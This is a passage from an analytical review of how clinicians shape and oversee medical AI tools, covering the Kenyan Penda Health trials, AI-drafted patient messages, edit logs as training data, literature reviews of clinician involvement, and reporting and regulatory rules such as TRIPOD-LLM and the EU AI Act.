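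Nobody has shown that reviewers are especially good at catching the worst errors, and experience doesn't fully protect them from being misled. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Review also makes a licensed person responsible for the decision, which patients and regulators may want, but that responsibility alone doesn't prevent mistakes.

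The argument against review is that doctors increasingly reject answers better than their own, and it applies well beyond medicine. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone. People with AI still usually did better than people without it. As models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to correct, but each mistaken correction does as much harm as before.

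These results are a good reason not to have doctors second-guess every diagnosis, but a weaker reason to drop review altogether, because much of a reviewer's work doesn't require diagnosing better than the model. Reviewers in Kyoto and in the AMIE study could check a draft against a record or a transcript, and they improved the Kyoto drafts considerably. For diagnosis, it may work better to have the doctor and the model answer separately and a second doctor examine only the cases where they disagree, but none of these trials tested that.

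### What simulated cases cannot show

A vignette gives the doctor and the model the same preselected facts. In a clinic, the doctor may also notice that the patient is confused, or know that they never take their tablets. This extra information, which vignettes leave out, could be the main reason to keep a reviewer. Everett and colleagues add that models may do unusually well on vignettes because their training text contains many of them. For both reasons, vignette trials probably make review look less useful than it is.

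Other features of these trials probably make clinician review look more useful than it would be in practice. The Pakistani trials put errors in half the cases, the mammography experiment put them in 12 of 40, and CORA was wrong about one time in eight. A doctor who has approved 200 good drafts in a row may barely read the next one. An hour-long session with volunteers can't reproduce that inattention, or the interruptions and full waiting room of a clinic.

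Trials with simulated patients also can't measure health outcomes. A wrong diagnosis scores zero on a vignette, but a real patient might recover anyway or return in two days with clearer symptoms. Another patient might die because a reviewer deleted a correct warning. Measuring these outcomes would require randomly assigning real patients to reviewed or unreviewed advice, which would be easiest to justify for low-risk requests such as routine prescription renewals.

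## Records from systems in clinical use

When clinicians use a model every day, the software records what the model suggested and what the clinician did next. These records cover the busy clinics that simulated trials leave out. But they almost never include patients who received the model's output without clinician review, so they are better evidence of how review works in practice than of how much it adds.

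### How Penda's alerts work

The most detailed records come from Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic chain. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used the first version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, in only about 60% of visits. They had to ask for its advice, and they often ignored correct advice.

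The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. When a clinician finishes typing in one part of the record, such as the diagnosis or medications, and moves to another, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, though they can then leave their decision unchanged.

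### What clinicians' feedback changed

Much of the clinicians' influence was on when the tool should interrupt them:

- Penda first tried checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the checks earlier.
- Early versions gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The missing questions were reasonable, but asking them all would have changed how the clinics worked. Penda relaxed that threshold by rewriting the prompt, and kept red alerts for missing vital signs.
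- Clinicians' comments in surveys and online meetings helped Penda stop the tool from asking for tests that its clinics don't offer.
- Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the advice often arrived too late. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

Clinicians gave a thumbs down to about 13% of the outputs they rated in the first two weeks, and to 4 to 7% in each later week. However, they rated only 12.5% of outputs.

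Penda also ran the tool in *shadow mode* for clinicians who didn't have access to it. The model checked their records and the software logged the alerts without showing them to anyone. This gave Penda a comparison group, which few records of this kind have. At first, both groups ended 35 to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as advisers and told each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% in the other group.

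The faster software, the better prompts and the coaching came within a few weeks of each other, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement was due to clinicians' feedback.

### Error rates with and without the alerts

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of a random sample of visits without knowing which visits involved the tool. The table covers March and April 2025, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avert one error.

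| Part of the visit | Errors without alerts | Errors with alerts | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The physician raters saw only the records, which may exaggerate the benefit. Clinicians with the alerts wrote longer notes (a median of about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490 without them), and raters have fewer gaps to mark as errors in a fuller note. That could explain a good part of the gain in history-taking, but it is less likely to explain the fall in wrong prescriptions. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

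The physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the last alert on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. For tests, the colour made no difference to the error rate.

The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. About eight days later, 3.8% of the patients who answered a follow-up call said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without the tool. This difference could easily be due to chance.

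### The later trial

An independently funded trial of the same tool followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and tracked more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients. Failures included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

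After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients seen with the tool and 24 without. The trial was only large enough to detect a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Notes were clearly better with the tool, as in the earlier study.

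Two features of the trial may have hidden some benefit. It began four days after the earlier rollout ended, in largely the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group had probably already spent 11 weeks with the alerts. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw them, and didn't fall in the other group. The trial also offered no incentives to use the tool.

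Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. A Nairobi clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, in a baby she would otherwise have sent home. The trial might well have counted the visit as a success even if she had sent the baby home.

### Ignored good advice, accepted bad advice

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the reviewers considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72%. In this system, then, clinicians failed to use good advice much more often than they received bad advice.

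The record doesn't always show why a clinician didn't follow the model's advice. During Penda's first month with the new version, a baby with a fever and low oxygen died after the model had repeatedly recommended oxygen. Red alerts didn't appear reliably at that stage, so the clinician may never have seen them. A log of only the advice and the final notes would make it look as if the clinician had rejected the advice.

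In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), an audit of the older version, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from mid-2024 and found harmful advice in 115. The advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of these and stayed out in the other 48 (42%). Clinicians probably didn't spot the problem in every one of the 48. They left their notes unchanged in 62% of all the visits, so they may simply have ignored the advice. However, the tool's advice led clinicians to remove a risk from their own notes in 118 visits.

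Penda's own audit of 100 outputs had found none harmful. If the true rate was 7.8%, as the larger audit suggests, the chance of finding no harmful advice in a sample of 100 would be less than one in a thousand. The two teams must have used different standards or looked at quite different cases, and Penda's result is the weaker evidence.

### Drafted replies to patients

American patients increasingly write to their clinicians through online portals, and many hospitals now have a model draft replies for clinicians to edit and send. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes records of more than 55,000 messages from 2023 and 2024. Clinicians used the drafts about 20% of the time, and their response times fell by 7%.

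*AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises findings that drafted replies went out faster, but that adopting the tool was associated with slower replies and clinicians did no less work after hours. Clinicians choose when to use a draft, and they probably do so for easy messages that they would have answered quickly anyway, which would explain the discrepancy.

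Records of edits can still show developers what to fix. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) reports on a study by Poursoltan and colleagues. Edits about interpreting clinical findings took the most time per message, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so common. Linking the model to the clinic's calendar might therefore save more time than improving its medical knowledge.

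Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026) reported that physicians may spend more time fixing AI-drafted replies to patients than they would writing replies themselves, based on the study *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026). The hospital does not allow the team's models to answer live messages, so no clinician edited a draft during the study. The team generated drafts for past messages and had a model compare them with replies that clinicians had written.

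The best model's figures imply something like this for a typical message:

- the clinician's reply makes 7 points, and the draft makes 15
- they share 3 points, so the clinician would delete 12 and add 4
- score = (2 × 3) ÷ (7 + 15) = 0.27

The Dartmouth team published a score of 0.26, which it describes as a 26% reduction in edits. Editing the draft takes 16 changes, compared with 22 for deleting it all and then writing the reply, but writing on a blank page would take only 7. Deleting a sentence is much quicker than composing one, so the draft might still save time. That makes the claim about workload plausible, but the study didn't measure it, and the team leaves the timing to future work.

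Part of the mismatch comes from differences between clinicians. When the team used one clinician's reply as the "draft" for another's, the score was 0.24, slightly worse than the best model's.

No live study here measured how often clinicians send drafts that contain errors, but Biro and colleagues simulated it in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians and 18 messages. Four of the drafts contained mistakes. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), physicians submitted 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* adds that the average physician missed two thirds of the mistakes, and that 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy. In roughly a quarter of cases, then, physicians must have edited a faulty draft without correcting the mistake.

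### Edit logs as training data

An edit log stores the patient's message, the model's draft and the reply the clinician sent. Developers can use each set as a preference label without extra annotation, treating the sent reply as the better answer and an unedited draft as approved. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stanford's hospital system collected 146,681 such sets in three months. By comparison, 111 physicians labelled 7,034 pairs for ClinAlign.

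The trouble is that busy clinicians leave errors standing, so silence is not approval. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. Clinicians send 40 of those unedited, as in the simulation, and also send half of the 900 good drafts unedited:

- unedited drafts: 40 + 450 = 490
- share of these with an error: 40 ÷ 490 = 8%

The error rate is 8% among the "approved" drafts and 10% among all drafts, so a clinician's approval is very weak evidence that a draft is correct. A model trained on the approved drafts would learn to repeat most of its own mistakes. Edits are also ambiguous, because clinicians change drafts to suit their own style as well as to correct them.

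Seegmiller and colleagues provide some evidence of what models learn from routine records. They fine-tuned three small models on 144,000 past clinician replies. Separately, 13 physicians and nurses helped to define eight themes that good replies contain, and the team trained the same models to prefer replies improved according to those themes. The table gives the share of replies that contained each element:

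| Element | Clinicians | Untrained models | Trained on past replies | Trained on clinicians' themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 2% | 29% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Plan in case things get worse | 22% | 18% | 2% | 25% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 23% | 28% |

Training on past replies stopped the models from offering an assessment in nearly every message, but it didn't teach them to ask questions. A question can change the whole reply. In one of Dartmouth's examples, a woman taking a reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The model suggested that her diet might need adjusting, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

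The comparison somewhat favours the themes, because paid clinicians wrote many of the replies in the first column with the themes as a guide. Even so, the models learned something from a small group's deliberate advice that they did not learn from 144,000 ordinary replies.

Chen and colleagues used their log to find errors rather than to train the drafting model. Physicians listed common errors, a model proposed more based on 1,000 sets, and a physician edited the result into 59 types. A model then checked new drafts against this list. It matched a physician's exact list of errors for 33 of 100 drafts, and for 50 when it was also given up to five replies to similar past messages.

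The physician found at least one error in 57 of those 100 drafts, but the sample deliberately over-represented drafts that the basic checker had flagged, which made up 43 of the 100 but only 22% of the full set of 1,570. Even if all 43 contained real errors, so did 14 of the 57 drafts the checker passed. Applying these rates to the full set gives 0.22 + 0.78 × 14/57, or about 41% of drafts with an error. This is a rough estimate from one physician using a broad definition of error, but it suggests that unedited drafts often contain errors.

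Shadow mode would give cleaner data. A hospital could have the model draft replies to a random sample of messages without showing the drafts to clinicians, then compare each draft with what the clinician wrote unaided. The clinician would still be writing under the usual time pressure, but the draft could not have influenced the reply.

### Labelling errors on purpose

Developers can pay clinicians to look for mistakes instead of treating their silence as approval. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates*, did this for software that summarises consultations. Clinicians labelled invented and missing information in the output of successive versions and judged whether each error could affect care. The developers used the labels to decide which changes to the prompts and workflow to keep. The clinicians' judgements distinguish changes that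 remove dangerous errors from changes that remove harmless slips, which a count of edits can't do.

They found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, and 44% of these could have affected the patient's care. If errors are independent, a 30-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination (1 − 0.9853³⁰) and about an 18% chance of containing one that could affect care. Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, which would lower both figures. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that spread may arise because some studies count sentences and others count whole summaries.

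The labels describe the software's output before a clinician corrects it. To learn how much review helps, a hospital would also need to label the notes clinicians signed and count how many of the serious errors remained.

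## Reviews of the literature and reporting rules

Projects that describe their clinicians' work in detail, such as ClinAlign and Penda Health's, may not be typical. Systematic and scoping reviews help check this, because reviewers search databases by fixed rules and count what they find. The reviews that examine clinicians' role in building tools most closely mostly cover *clinical decision support*, software that advises clinicians about a particular patient. Most of that software predicts a risk from patient data rather than writing text.

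### Who took part, and when

Schwartz, Moy and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80 studies of hospital tools in *Clinician involvement in research on machine learning-based predictive clinical decision support*. About 76 described building and testing a model, and about 21 of those (28%) mentioned clinical experts. In nearly half of the 21, the experts checked whether the model was clinically correct or relevant. Clinicians mostly took part when developers set the specification or when a hospital tried the finished tool. They took part less often in the steps in between, when developers choose the variables, clean the data and supply the correct answers.

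Critics objected that clinicians often co-write such papers and shape the tool without the paper describing their role. In *Response to: Looking for clinician involvement under the wrong lamp post* (2021), Schwartz and colleagues agreed that they had shown only that involvement is rarely reported, not that it rarely happens. But they added that a co-author who only does research or management can't offer what a practising user can. The 28% figure therefore probably underestimates how many teams had clinicians' help, though it may overestimate how many had help from the people who would use the tool.

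In *Inclusion of Clinicians in the Development and Evaluation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, Tulk Jesso, Kelliher and colleagues (2022) reviewed 45 articles and looked at when clinicians were consulted. Designers of a working tool wrote 24 of the articles. Twelve of these 24 teams reported clinicians' feedback only after finishing the design, nine had consulted clinicians before starting, and five consulted them at least three times along the way. Tulk Jesso and colleagues write in their abstract that 19 of the 24 consulted clinicians late. Those 19 seem to be all the teams that didn't consult clinicians throughout, and at least four of them must have consulted clinicians before starting.

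The most recent review of this kind, *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026), covers 37 studies found in a search that ran to February 2026. Only eight used terms such as "co-design" or "participatory design". In several of the others, clinicians mainly gave interviews or tried out a prototype. Clinicians in six projects helped choose the variables the model learned from, but developers mostly decided how the model itself worked.

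These reviews may understate how much influence clinicians can now have, because a doctor who edits a rubric or labels a preference directly changes a language model's training signal. No review here makes the same count for language models. Ding and colleagues' review of what professionals do at each stage gives only examples.

None of these reviews can show whether involving clinicians helps. Tulk Jesso and colleagues and Rambach and colleagues excluded projects without clinicians, so they had no comparison group. Schwartz and colleagues included such projects, but their aim was to count how often clinicians took part. They called for research on whether clinicians' participation makes hospitals more likely to adopt a tool. Rambach and colleagues list benefits that the projects reported, such as more relevant requirements and clearer displays, but the published accounts usually had too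 little detail to trace a particular design decision to something a clinician had said. The record of the MeditronFO panel's edits is unusually good in this respect.

### Mostly physicians

Fifteen of the 24 tools in Tulk Jesso and colleagues' review were for physicians and four were for nurses. Rambach and colleagues found physicians in nearly every project, nurses in many and therapists in a few. They argue that the mix of professions affects what information a tool has. Nurses see patients for longer and notice small changes in behaviour, but hospital software often doesn't record these observations in a form that a model can use. A doctor who reviews the data may not notice that these observations are missing.

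The same is probably true of language models, since physicians made up most of the panels at OpenAI, ClinAlign and SafeMed-R1. *Stakeholder-centric participation in large language models enhanced health systems* (Wang, Yan et al., 2025) cites a survey of 1,721 passages from the literature that express someone's view of clinical AI. Physicians supplied 70%, patients 11.4%, caregivers 7.7%, developers 7.5% and administrators or policymakers 3.4%. These shares total 100%, so the survey either counted nurses under another heading or left them out.

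### When almost every study has a human in it

Some reviews of language models report much higher involvement. In *Large Language Models in Lung Cancer* (2025), 26 of 28 studies (93%) reported human involvement in designing, running or evaluating the system. This figure measures something different from Schwartz and colleagues' 28%, since it would include a study in which someone only graded some answers at the end, whether or not that person was a clinician.

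*Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (2026) reviews 19 studies of systems that turn speech into notes and other clinical text. People evaluated the language model's output in 14 of the studies, and clinicians or other domain experts assessed the system in eight. So even if most medical language models have "a human in the loop", that human may not be a clinician.

### Who wrote the training examples

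Instruction-tuning datasets are sets of questions and good answers that developers use to fine-tune models. Nazar, Nazar and colleagues (2025), in *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, describe three ways to make one: experts write everything, a model writes everything, or experts write a first set and a model produces more like it. MeditronFO's vignettes used the last method. The paper is a tutorial for clinicians, not a count of who wrote the existing datasets.

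*Generative Language Models for Disease Treatment Recommendations* (2026) lists the fine-tuning datasets with more than 1,000 samples in the studies it covers and marks each as real, AI-generated or mixed. The "real" label includes data that clinicians didn't write to teach a model, such as a set of 744,000 abstracts, textbook passages and articles about eye disease, and a set of 1,020 medical records and scan reports from a hospital in Dalian, China.

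Clinicians and medical researchers presumably wrote most of this text, but they wrote it for colleagues, not to train models. When the Dartmouth team trained models on clinicians' past replies, it found that this difference matters. A more useful table would also show which examples clinicians wrote for training and which AI-generated examples they checked.

### How researchers test medical language models

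The typical test is small. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* (2024) includes 89 studies in which medical professionals judged a model's answers:

| Number of evaluators | Studies |
|---|---|
| One | 5 |
| Two | 43 |
| Three | 13 |
| Four | 3 |
| Five or more | 17 |
| Not stated | 8 |

Nearly two thirds of the studies that reported the number of questions used 50 or fewer. If a model gives 50 answers and none is dangerous, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 6%. Two evaluators also can't settle a disagreement by majority vote. The Israeli study in which five physicians rated answers to 25 dilemmas is much closer to the norm than HealthBench, which used 262 physicians. ClinAlign's physicians cost about $15,000, so a company can afford a bigger panel, but a hospital department with no research budget perhaps can't.

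In 76 of the 89 studies, the researchers did nothing to improve the prompt, so some of them probably understated what their models could do.

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam et al., 2024) draws on a literature review to propose a standard procedure called QUEST. Evaluators first define the model's goals, its tasks and the people it will affect. They then carry out the evaluation and adjudicate, and finally score and review the results. A shared procedure would make studies easier to compare, though evaluators who follow it could still choose easy questions.

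Bedi and colleagues examined 519 studies that tested language models in healthcare, published between January 2022 and February 2024, and found that 5%, or about 26, used data from real patient care. According to *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, which summarises their findings, billing codes and prescriptions each accounted for 0.2% of the applications, or about one study each.

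According to the same summary, 95.4% of the studies looked only at accuracy. That can't be right, because Wang and colleagues report that 47% also measured how comprehensive the answers were and 15.8% looked at fairness, bias or toxicity. Few studies looked at deployment, such as cost or speed (4.6%), or at whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy (1.2%).

The share of studies that use real data may be higher in some specialties or in newer work. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (2025) found that 45 of 187 studies (24%) used real data. Another 48 didn't describe their data well enough to tell, so the true share could be between 24% and 50%. In 63 of the studies, researchers compared the model with ophthalmologists.

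The Kenyan trials, the studies of patient messages and the tests on French records in Lausanne are therefore unusual in using real patients' data.

A 2021 review by Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues, *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems*, found no robust evidence in 37 studies that machine-learning tools improved clinicians' diagnoses. Several later trials with language models did find an improvement, so that conclusion is out of date. Far fewer studies have tested the reverse, whether doctors improve a model's performance.

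### What the rules require

A *reporting guideline* is a list of what researchers should describe when they publish a study. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 guidance documents published up to September 2024, including reporting guidelines, advice on methods and checklists for judging studies. Nine made no recommendation about healthcare practitioners. Four of the formal reporting guidelines covered practitioners as users of the decision support tool, and none covered them as experts who help build it.

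A team could therefore follow these guidelines without disclosing how many physicians, if any, had worked on its model. Evans and colleagues warn that researchers may treat a reporting guideline as a guide to good methods, and then overlook whatever it leaves out. They also found no document that recommended involving practitioners in preparing data or in monitoring a tool after release. Clinicians did both jobs in projects such as SafeMed-R1 and Penda's.

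Some of the best-known rules are reporting guidelines. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small trials of a decision-support tool with real patients, TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies of prediction models, and TRIPOD-LLM (2025) adapts TRIPOD+AI to language models. American, British and Canadian regulators published ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices in 2021, and an international forum of device regulators adopted a version in 2025. The World Health Organization issued guidance on large multimodal models in 2024. The European Union's AI Act (2024) is the only law among these.

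| Document | What it requires or recommends about clinicians | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | Describe the users, how they learned the tool, and how often they agreed with it or changed their minds | Formal consensus of experts |
| TRIPOD+AI | Describe the intended users and the expertise they need | Formal consensus of experts |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Describe who labelled the data, including any models that did so, and how far they agreed | Formal consensus of experts |
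| Good machine learning practice | Use expertise from several disciplines throughout, and test the person and the AI as a team | Not stated |
| WHO guidance | Involve health professionals and patients from the early stages of development | Ethical principles and expert advice |
| EU AI Act | Let a competent person understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Protection of health, safety and rights |

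TRIPOD-LLM came out after Evans and colleagues had finished their search, and it closes part of the gap they found. Its rules would have required LLM4Sweat to describe the language model that served as its "specialists" wherever that model labelled data.

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI that needs an outside body's approval as a medical device. A general chatbot that answers health questions may therefore fall outside the rule. A hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, though the rule doesn't mention doctors. Under the original timetable, these duties apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

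### Evidence or accountability

Of the 32 documents that Evans and colleagues reviewed, 13 were based on their authors' opinions or experience and eight on a large, documented consensus process. Seven drew on expert panels, literature reviews or case studies. The other four, all from government bodies, didn't explain how their authors arrived at the recommendations. None were based on an experiment that compared tools built with and without clinicians.

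Expert opinion can still be right. In its guide, the British health department warns developers against adding clinical input on quality and safety too late, and Penda found much the same when it had to move its checks earlier in the visit. But developers can't tell from a rule based on opinion how much clinician involvement is enough or which kind is worth paying for.

Some requirements are also easy to meet. NICE, which assesses treatments and technology for the health service in England, recommends that developers show either that relevant professionals took part in design, development or testing, or that those professionals support the tool's deployment. A consultant's letter of support could satisfy the second option even if no clinician had changed the product.

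The AI Act's rule is mainly about control and accountability. Its drafters expected people to rely too much on machines, and the rule requires that overseers be able to stay aware of that tendency. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan. A hospital with such doctors as reviewers might well comply with the law.

DECIDE-AI could produce more evidence if it required researchers to report both how often users changed their minds and whether each change was right. Readers could then work out how many errors users corrected and how many they added. Most reporting rules would need only small changes to require this.

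Physicians' organisations also base their case largely on responsibility. On 30 September 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) and five other American physician groups objected to claims that AI is better informed than doctors (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). They argued that physicians see patients in context and "take responsibility for the care they provide". In an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 85% wanted a say in whether their practice adopts AI.

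The groups were responding to a dispute. Earlier that month, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla had concluded in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone is likely to do better at cognitive medical work than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that some of the studies they relied on were simulations. That objection is fair, but it also applies to the Kyoto trial, in which doctors clearly improved a model's drafts, because that trial used invented patients.
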